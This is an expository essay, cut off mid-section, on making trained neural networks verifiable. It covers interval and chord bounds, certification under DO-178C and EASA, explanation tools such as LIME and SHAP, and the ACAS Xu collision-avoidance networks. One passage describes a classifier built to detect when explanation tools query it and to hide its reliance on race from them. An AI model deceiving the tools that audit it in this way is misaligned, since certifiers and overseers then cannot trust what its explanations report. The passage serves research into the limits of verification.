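# Abstracting and explaining learned systems so that they can be verified

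## What a verifier needs from a learned component

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Hardware companies rely on it when they design integrated circuits, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. It requires a description of the system that a proof tool can analyze, and for a circuit or a program the design supplies one. A trained neural network has no such design. Training adjusts thousands of numerical weights (billions in large models) until the network reproduces a set of examples. The weights determine every output but contain no explanation of why an output is right.

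Researchers have tried two remedies, on systems ranging from aircraft collision avoidance to language models. Abstraction replaces the network with a simpler model during analysis. Explanation describes how the network produces its outputs, in a form that a proof tool or an engineer can use. Both give the verifier a substitute for the network. The verifier is the proof tool or human assessor that must establish that the requirement holds. A proof about the substitute is useful only if it carries over to the network that will run, which depends on how the two are related.

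### Inputs and answers

A verification tool takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a specification, Φ, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), the tool reports either that S satisfies Φ in E, sometimes with a proof, or that it does not, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. Seshia wrote the verification question as "Does S || E satisfy φ?" in the slides of a 2021 talk, where the bars mean that the system and environment run together.

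Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from the older formula M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P", and explains that verifiers often add an environment model, E, to make their assumptions explicit. E might model the operating system if M is a device driver, or the physical surroundings if M is a controller. The resulting proof holds only for environments that E describes.

Seshia and his co-authors use automatic emergency braking as their example. S consists of a camera, a neural network that detects obstacles in the images, a controller that applies the brakes, and the vehicle. E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the driver. Φ requires the car to keep a safe distance from everything else on the road. The system forms a closed loop, since each braking action changes what the camera records next. Engineers know how to model most of S, but not the detection network.

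### A small network and its bounds

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the result. The commonest such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the definition with a network of one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

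y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first hidden neuron has the value 3, the second has the value 0, and y is 3. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. For positive x, the network computes y = x, which is at most 1. For negative x, it computes y = −2x, which is at most 2. The true range of the output is therefore [0, 2], and the requirement "y is at most 2.5" holds with a margin of 0.5.

We can see this by inspection for two neurons, but a large network requires a procedure. Elboher et al. frame the problem as a search for an input that meets the input condition (here, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1) and produces an output that breaks the requirement (here, y > 2.5). If no such input exists, the requirement holds. The search is NP-complete even for simple networks and specifications, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most practical tools therefore work with an approximation.

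Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing computer programs, is the standard way to build an abstraction of a learned component. It runs the computation on sets of values instead of single values. The analyst chooses a family of sets that a computer can store compactly and gives each basic operation a version that acts on those sets. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, call the set version f# of an operation f sound if f(S) ⊆ f#(S) for every set S in the family, which means that f#(S) contains every value f can produce from S. A sequence of sound operations is also sound, so it is enough to check addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU once each.

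Intervals are the family that takes the least computation, since they need only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], and ReLU turns each of these intervals into [0, 1]. The output y then lies in [0, 1] + 2·[0, 1] = [0, 3]. This interval is sound because it contains the true range, [0, 2], but it is too loose to prove the requirement that y is at most 2.5, even though the requirement is true.

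An output of 3 is impossible because both hidden neurons would need the value 1, which would take x = 1 and x = −1 at once. Mirman and his co-authors trace this kind of error to the step at which a network sends one value to two places. The possible pairs (x, x) form a diagonal line, but the interval version of the step keeps the whole square around that line, including many pairs that no input can produce. Every later operation then works on the square.

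A sound abstraction covers everything the original can do, so any safety property that holds for the abstraction also holds for the original. A violation in the abstraction, however, may not occur in the original. For example, the intervals above allow hidden values of 1 and 0.9, which give y = 2.8 and break the requirement, but no x in [−1, 1] produces both values. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample. The verifier has to test each reported violation against the real network and, if it is spurious, make the abstraction more detailed, which is called refinement.

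### Paying for precision

One refinement is to split the input range at zero and compute the intervals separately for each half. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is always 0 and the output lies in [0, 2]. On [0, 1] the second neuron is always 0 and the output lies in [0, 1]. Together the two results give the exact range, [0, 2]. However, each neuron whose sum may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

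Another refinement keeps one run and stores more about each neuron. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the straight line (x + 1)/2, the chord that joins its endpoints, and ReLU(−x) lies below (1 − x)/2. If these lines take the place of the upper interval bounds, the output satisfies

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + 2·(1 − x)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5x

and the right-hand side is never more than 2. The two lines keep the link with x that the intervals lost: when one rises, the other falls. The requirement now has a proof, at the cost of a linear expression for each neuron where two numbers sufficed before. The description is still not exact. At x = 0 it allows any output up to 1.5, while the network gives 0.

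How well such bounds work depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The formula y = 3·ReLU(x) − 2x describes the same function as the example, and a network can realise it with one more neuron that stays active throughout the range. The bounds come out quite differently:

| Analysis on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) | 3·ReLU(x) − 2x |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
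| Intervals | [0, 3] | [−2, 5] |
| Split at zero, then intervals | [0, 2] | [−2, 3] |
| Chord above, zero below | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Split at zero, then chords | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) generalizes this observation. For a function with one lowest point and no flat stretch, the chord method cannot give exact bounds if the network uses a single ReLU at that point, but it can if the network uses a pair of ReLUs that face in opposite directions. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy on examples and does not account for this difference.

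Developers can train networks so that interval analysis can verify them, and many have done so because interval analysis takes little compute. Mirman et al. proved that this approach has a limit. They considered three points on a line, each with a label that the network must preserve in a region around the point. For any ReLU network that classifies these points, there is some true statement of this kind that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer, using points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels. If each label must hold within a distance α of its point, interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. Some networks with one hidden layer do preserve these labels, so the limit comes from interval analysis rather than from what the networks can represent.

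The paper offers these theorems as a partial explanation for a gap that practitioners had already met. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best classifiers of the time got more than 95% of images right, while the best result with a proof that small changes to the image would not alter the answer was about 60%. The theorems apply only to intervals and not to tighter methods such as chords, but those methods need more computation per neuron, which limits the size of network that anyone can check.

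### Surrogates and explanations

Many simplified models come with no guarantee of coverage. A surrogate is a simpler model trained or extracted to imitate a network, and its makers usually judge it by faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes. One surrogate for the example network is 1.5·|x|, which has the right shape and is never wrong by more than 0.5. It also never exceeds 1.5, so a verifier could prove that its output y is at most 1.8. But the network outputs 2 at x = −1, so that property is false for the network.

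Intervals err in the opposite direction, by including too much, so a proof about them also holds for the network. A proof about a surrogate can be extended to the network too, if someone proves a limit on how far their outputs can differ on every allowed input. If the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.5, the bound of 1.5 on the surrogate becomes a bound of 2 on the network, which meets the requirement that y is at most 2.5. An average error measured on test inputs is not enough, because the violation may occur at an untested input.

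Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision, or for the decisions near one input. A global explanation accounts for the network's behaviour over its whole input range. For the example network at x = 0.5, a local explanation is that the second neuron contributes nothing when x is between 0 and 1, so y equals x there. This covers only half of the input range. The statement "y is x for positive x and −2x for negative x" is global, and it is enough to decide whether the network meets the requirement. It is short because the network is tiny. A network with n hidden neurons can have exponentially many linear pieces, and a full list of them would be no easier to analyse than the weights.

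### The Verified AI proposal

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is a position paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley. They published it in 2016 after a workshop on safety and control for AI at Carnegie Mellon University and revised it in 2017 and 2020. A journal article followed in 2022. The paper names five obstacles to proving properties of systems that contain machine learning and pairs each with a principle for overcoming it. The third obstacle is modeling the learned component.

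In traditional verification, they note, the system is a known program or circuit, and modelling it means leaving out irrelevant detail. With a neural network, it is hard to say which detail is irrelevant. The networks in their own braking experiments had up to 60 million parameters and tens of layers, and their inputs included both discrete and continuous quantities. Some learning systems also keep changing after deployment, so a proof about their current weights may not hold later. A component's specification may also make sense only in context. For example, whether a detection error matters depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

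The 2017 version proposes first abstracting the learned component into a formalism for which efficient verification methods exist or can be developed. Because many learning algorithms come with only probabilistic guarantees, it predicts that this will require logics that can express probabilities. The 2020 version cites abstract interpretation of neural networks as a promising advance.

They also asked that if a learned component reports how unsure it is of an output, the model of the whole system include that figure. They recommend, among other formalisms, the convex Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another under each action. The convex version lets those probabilities vary within a set, such as an interval around an estimate, and the verifier reasons about the worst case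 in the set. Suppose we estimate from tests that the camera network has a 5% chance of missing a pedestrian in one frame, with a margin from 3% to 7%. If frames are independent, the chance of two misses in a row is 0.25% at the estimate and 0.49% at the upper end of the margin. A proof that used 0.25% could therefore certify an unsafe car.

Seshia and colleagues also argue that modelling becomes easier if the learner explains how each prediction follows from data and background knowledge, and they want these explanations to be "compatible with the modeling languages used in formal methods". This is a stricter requirement than most work on explainable AI attempts to meet. A picture that highlights the influential pixels may help an engineer, but a proof tool needs a logical formula, an automaton or something else with a defined meaning. The 2017 text adds that explanation could be useful when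 the car violates its specification, because existing methods for locating the cause of a counterexample might show whether the network was responsible.

### Explanation as proof

The paper acknowledges that the idea is old and refers to explanation-based generalization, a line of machine-learning research from the 1980s. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) gave that research a common form. Most learning methods, then as now, look for features that many examples share, and they cannot justify the general rules they arrive at. Mitchell and his co-authors wanted a program to learn a justified rule from a single example. By an explanation, they meant a proof that the example fits the concept.

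Explanation-based generalization takes four inputs: a definition of the concept, one example of it, a domain theory (rules and facts about the subject) and an "operationality criterion", which specifies the terms the learned rule must be written in. In one illustration, the concept is a pair of objects, one of which can safely be stacked on the other. By definition, a stack is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box, of volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue end table. The domain theory includes the rules that weight is volume times density and that an end table weighs 5 by default.

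The program first proves that the example is safe because the box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter. The proof does not use colour, so the program ignores it. The program then works backwards through the proof to find what each step requires. This gives the general rule that stacking x on y is safe if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the program follows only the reasoning in that one proof. The rule does not cover a heavy box on a table that is not fragile, although the definition counts that stack as safe too.

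Mitchell and his co-authors compare the backward step with Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, a tool for proving programs correct, which describe all the starting states from which a program is certain to reach a desired result. The same reasoning works on the small ReLU network, with its weights serving as the domain theory. Starting from x = 0.5, we can prove that y is at most 1, and the proof uses only the fact that x lies between 0 and 1. This condition on the inputs is a sufficient explanation, meaning that it guarantees the conclusion however everything else varies within the stated range.

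The stacking rule is only as reliable as the theory behind it, which assumes that an end table weighs 5 by default. A modern network that detects pedestrians in camera images lacks such a theory, because nobody has a domain theory from which to prove that a given pattern of pixels is a person. The network's weights can be used to prove that it will output "pedestrian", but not that the output is correct.

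The operationality criterion is also difficult to apply. A condition on a million pixel values is exact but of little use to an engineer, while "a person is standing within 20 metres" is useful but hard to define in pixels. DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning*, a reply in the journal's next issue, raised six objections to the framework, and one of the main ones concerned the framework's treatment of operationality. The 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* addresses the same difficulty with what it calls a semantic feature space, which describes a scene by the positions and properties of its objects. A verifier can search that smaller space for failures and use a renderer to turn each scene into an image for the network. The results then apply only to scenes the renderer can produce, so their value for real roads depends on how realistic the renderer is.

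### Specifying the whole system

Even with a perfect model of the detection network, the verifier would have no specification Φ for it, since nobody can define a pedestrian mathematically. "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" recommends specifying the behavior of the whole system instead. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state formally and does not mention the network. The 2017 version suggested that a formal specification of the learned component "may be unnecessary". The 2020 version is more cautious. It recommends starting from the whole system and deriving constraints on the perception component's output, which serve as a partial specification for that component. These constraints don't have to be human-readable, as long as they are strong enough to guarantee the system's requirement.

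This seems right for cases like braking, where the harm is physical and a distance captures it. However, it moves much of the difficulty from Φ to E. A claim about distances on a road needs a model of everything that can happen on the road, and the paper concedes that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. The traditional answer is to let the environment do anything within broad limits. Like using intervals, this is sound because it covers every real possibility, but it also covers unrealistic ones. In city traffic, nearly always some conceivable movement of other vehicles causes a crash, so the verifier reports too many spurious counterexamples to be useful. Probabilities estimated from data would make the model tighter, but the estimates can be wrong.

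For these reasons, the paper concludes that proofs at design time will probably not be enough. It recommends that the running system monitor the assumptions its proof depends on and switch to a simpler, verified backup when one fails. The researchers had extracted assumptions that a system could monitor, but by their account in 2020 only "in very simple cases".

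## Why a trained network is hard to explain to certifiers and proof tools

Aircraft certification is a detailed example of what human assessors ask for. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. Aviation authorities accept compliance with it as grounds for approving software. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst failure it could contribute to. A developer has 71 objectives to meet at Level A, which covers catastrophic failures, and none at Level E, which covers failures with no effect on safety.

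### Traceability and coverage

Under DO-178C, developers break each system requirement down into software requirements, refine these until a programmer can code from them, and record every link in both directions. For example, if an alarm must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an assessor can trace that requirement to one comparison in the code and to the tests that exercise it. The assessor can also check which requirement each line of code serves, because a line that serves none may do something nobody intended.

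Engineers write tests from the requirements and then check those tests by measuring structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A also requires, for each condition in a decision, a pair of tests showing that the condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough to meet the Level A coverage requirement for the alarm: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code.

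The program that runs a neural network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. An assessor can trace the loop to a requirement to evaluate the network, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and the assessor cannot trace any single weight to a requirement.

Coverage is just as uninformative. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), a storage fault could turn the 2 into a 20. A test with x = 3 would still give the correct output, 3. It switches the first neuron on and the second off, so it runs every line and takes both branches of the ReLU comparison. Coverage is complete even by the Level A measure, because each decision has only one condition. But at x = −1 the faulty network outputs 20 instead of 2.

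In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2017) found the same thing in full-sized networks, where ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code but activated at most about a third of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test suite activates. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs. Individual neurons have no requirements attached to them, so activating one does not check whether the network meets any particular requirement.

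The industry reached a similar view of its own standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing software, hardware and system standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. SAE International describes it as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used".

### What EASA asks for instead

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out its alternative in a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper previews future rules and is not yet binding. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or act under a person's oversight (Level 2). The existing software rules still apply to the code that runs the network. For everything those rules don't cover, EASA introduces learning assurance, a set of planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have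 found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result generalizes to new data and tolerates disturbances.

Much of the burden therefore shifts to the data. Applicants must define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions the component is built for, such as ranges of brightness, blur or weather. They must show that their data represent that domain completely, and keep separate data sets for training, validation and testing. They must also bound the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in service. One bound that EASA quotes is

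gap < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d and N both at one million, the bound is about 0.83, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong 83% of the time. Lowering it to 0.01 would take more than 120 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests deriving others from a large test set.

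EASA's paper distinguishes two audiences for explanations. One consists of developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need technical detail. Applicants must list who in this group needs an explanation and why, and document the methods that provide it. These explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and provide evidence that there is no unintended behaviour. They may cover the whole model or a single output. For single outputs, EASA gives local approximations and saliency maps as illustrative methods, both taken from *CoDANN II*, a report it wrote with the avionics company Daedalean. The system must also report its confidence in each output, detect inputs outside its design domain and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

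Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need shorter explanations. These must be clear, arrive when they are useful, and let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. For example, if a system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a real-time explanation may have no benefit, and according to the paper it can come afterwards. Applicants must also ensure that each explanation is valid.

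EASA does not claim that all this matches the old level of assurance. At first it will not accept learned items at the two most critical development levels, A and B, and it will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but says current research leaves them "limited to local evaluations".

In November 2025, EASA proposed extending this framework with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. It presents the notice as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper came out in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or no human, and the consultation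 ran until 12 August.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which EASA (2026) prepared for a September meeting of aviation authorities, still lists Issue 03 as proposed. In it, EASA also concedes that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system, as they do for conventional software. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that EASA now treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor would then learn that an output occurred under conditions the developer had planned for, but not why it was correct.

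The industry's own standard is unfinished. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it and will publish it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE had earlier scheduled publication for the end of 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then listed June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still marks the document as a draft. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

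### No definition in pixels

A human assessor can accept a well-chosen test set as evidence that a network recognizes pedestrians, but a proof tool needs a formula that specifies which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. The only programs that identify these arrays tolerably well are other trained networks, and proving that two networks agree would not establish that either is right.

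Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled, let every pixel value change by at most a small ε, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. The person thus defines "pedestrian" one image at a time. But the allowed changes match human judgement poorly. If the camera shifts by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of a dark coat against a white wall go from dark to bright. The new image lies far outside any small ε, although the scene has hardly changed. Even a million such proofs would leave almost every street scene uncovered. EASA's paper notes a related difficulty, that some parameters of a vision system's design domain will need a "semantic approach".

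### On, off and exponentially many cases

Even with a precise property, the search for a violation can take too long. Once we fix which ReLU neurons are on (passing their sum along) and which are off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly check whether any input in that case violates the property. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

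Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method can avoid this growth in general unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. A simplified version of the translation needs only one hidden layer:

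- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with two neurons that compute ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). This sum reaches 1 only if x is exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true).
- Each clause becomes one neuron. For "a or b or not c" the network computes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false.
- The output adds everything up.

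With v variables and k clauses, the output can reach v + k only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for proving that the output stays below v + k would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Given a violating combination of neuron states, one linear program can check it, so the problem is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

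This result describes the worst case. A network with one input and one layer of n neurons can produce at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations, since each neuron switches at a single point on the line. Verification tools also compute bounds to find the neurons that stay on or off throughout the allowed input range, then split cases only for the rest. A wider range leaves more neurons undecided, so tools can often prove a property for a small region around one input but run out of time on the whole input space.

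### Different weights, similar scores

An engineer reading a conventional program can assume that its structure reflects design decisions, but much of a trained network's structure is accidental. Reordering the neurons in a 100-neuron layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

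Training runs that start from different random weights usually produce different functions. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images with altered contrast or other corruptions, so standard test accuracy was not enough to identify the more robust copies.

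A proof or explanation that refers to particular neurons therefore applies to only one set of weights and must be redone when the network is retrained. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible and stable under small changes to the data, which controls performance but does not make the weights meaningful. Even copying a finished network to an aircraft computer can change it slightly, through rounding or a different number format. EASA expects applicants to need specific methods, possibly formal ones, to show that the network's properties still hold after the transfer.

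### Neurons with several meanings

A proof would be easier to write if each neuron stood for one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so the premise "if this neuron is active, the image contains a cat" would be false.

Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained the network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but when each was rarely active, it stored all five as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour,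 which the network can cancel by subtracting a threshold.

The arrangement works because two features are seldom active together. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the reading for the absent feature is 0.62, and a threshold of 0.31 no longer removes it. Training reduces the average error, which such inputs hardly affect. But a proof has to cover them if the specification allows them, however rare.

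### Learning after the check

The proof that the two-neuron network never outputs more than 2.5 for x between −1 and 1 holds only for its current weights. If the network keeps learning in service and the second neuron's outgoing weight changes from 2 to 2.6, the largest output becomes 2.6 and the property is false. One training step typically changes every weight a little, and engineers have no general rule for identifying which changes matter.

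EASA's guidance avoids the problem by having developers freeze the model's weights after training. Changing the model later means assessing it again. This is simple, but it gives up the ability to adapt, which is the reason for continued learning.

Reusing work from an earlier proof makes a repeated proof faster. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee, Misailovic and colleagues (2023) saved the case splits from one proof and used them to guide the proof for a slightly altered network. The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A system that updates every few seconds would need a far larger speedup. An alternative is to prove the property in advance for a range of weights. In the example, any outgoing weight up to 2.5 is safe if the others stay fixed, so the system could accept updates within that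 limit and reject the rest. With millions of weights, the ranges have to be narrow, or the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues build a separate program, called a shield, instead of verifying the learner. The shield is built from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment, and it replaces any action that could lead to a violation of the specification. The guarantee holds even if the learner's weights change, but it depends on the model of the environment, and someone still has to write the specification in terms the shield can observe.

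### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Most engineers who want to explain a network use one of a few standard tools. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the output, measured in the simplest version by the output's gradient. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It credits each feature with the average change in the expected output when that feature's value is revealed, taken over every order in which the values could be revealed.

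A premise in a proof has to be true for every input it covers. These tools report a slope, a fitted line or an average without giving a region where it is guaranteed to hold. In the two-neuron network, the gradient is 1 at x = 0.5 but −2 for every negative x, and the gradient at 0.5 can't be used to work out where the change occurs. If LIME samples evenly between −1 and 1 with equal weights, the best-fitting line is 0.75 − 0.5x. On that interval the line never exceeds 1.25 while the network reaches 2, so the line is as unsafe a premise as the surrogate 1.5·|x|.

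SHAP scores can mislead even when they are computed exactly. Take a function of two on/off inputs, a and b, that outputs 1 when both are on, 0 when only one is on and 3 when both are off, with all four cases equally likely. To explain the output when both are on, SHAP starts from the average output, 1. Learning that a is on lowers the expected output to 0.5, and then learning that b is on raises it back to 1. So a contributes −0.5 when it is revealed first and, by symmetry, +0.5 when it is revealed second. SHAP averages over the two orders, so a and b both score zero, even though switching off either input changes the output from 1 to 0. *Explainability Is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives classifiers in which features that matter to a decision score zero while irrelevant features score higher.

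### Tests and impossibility results

Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they reflected the edges in the image more than the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks had confounded the comparison. When a picture has only one prominent object, maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. On tasks they designed, some of the earlier conclusions did not hold. This weakens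 the case against particular methods, but a map from a method that passes such a test still cannot serve as a premise in a verification argument.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built a classifier to deceive these two explanation tools. Both tools query a model on artificial inputs that often look different from real data, and the classifier detected the difference. It used race to classify real criminal-justice records and an irrelevant feature to classify artificial ones, so the explanations reported the irrelevant feature as important. This matters to a certifier who relies on a developer's explanations, because the developer has a reason to want favourable ones.

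*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that also applies to models that were not built to deceive. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate scores. For model families as flexible as neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing at telling whether, say, a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

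In the on/off example, each score becomes 0.375 if the output with both inputs off is 0 instead of 3, and −0.5 if it is 7, although the effect of switching off one input is the same in all three versions. The scores change because they have to account for both nearby and distant behaviour, and no one can separate the two afterwards. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend first deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it, which often works better.

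### The case for debugging

Defenders of these tools reply that engineers use them to find faults, which doesn't require every explanation to be right. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. An engineer can check whether the model relies on snow by editing it out of the picture, so the explanation only has to suggest what to check.

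That defence seems right, but it depends on recognizing the fault when it appears. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in training images and checked that the networks relied on them. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a slight background blur.

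*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) replaces the expected output in SHAP's definition with a quantity tied to the decision, which removes the known misleading cases. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives fast exact algorithms for several versions of SHAP on some simpler models, but proves that the same versions are intractable for many neural networks. In practice, engineers will keep estimating the scores from samples, without a guarantee for any particular decision.

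Under EASA's guidance, explanations should help both to detect remaining bias and to show the absence of unintended behaviour. A saliency map may help with detecting bias, which is a debugging task, but no collection of maps can establish the absence of unintended behaviour, because that is a claim about every input in the design domain. Issue 02 requires applicants to ensure that explanations for operators are valid, but it proposes no way to show that they are.

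## Aircraft collision avoidance: merging neurons into a smaller network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems under development to improve on TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft must carry today. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, meaning it can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3.

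Developers first stored the advisories in a large lookup table indexed by sensor measurements. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that this table takes over 2 gigabytes of memory, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing it with neural networks, and an array of 45 small networks can do so in less than 3 megabytes. The networks can also outperform the table in places, because their outputs vary smoothly instead of jumping from one entry to the next.

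That smoothness makes the networks harder to certify. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an answer at every point between them. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory at an untested point.

### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance ρ to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers divided the last two into a few discrete values and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network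 has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters.

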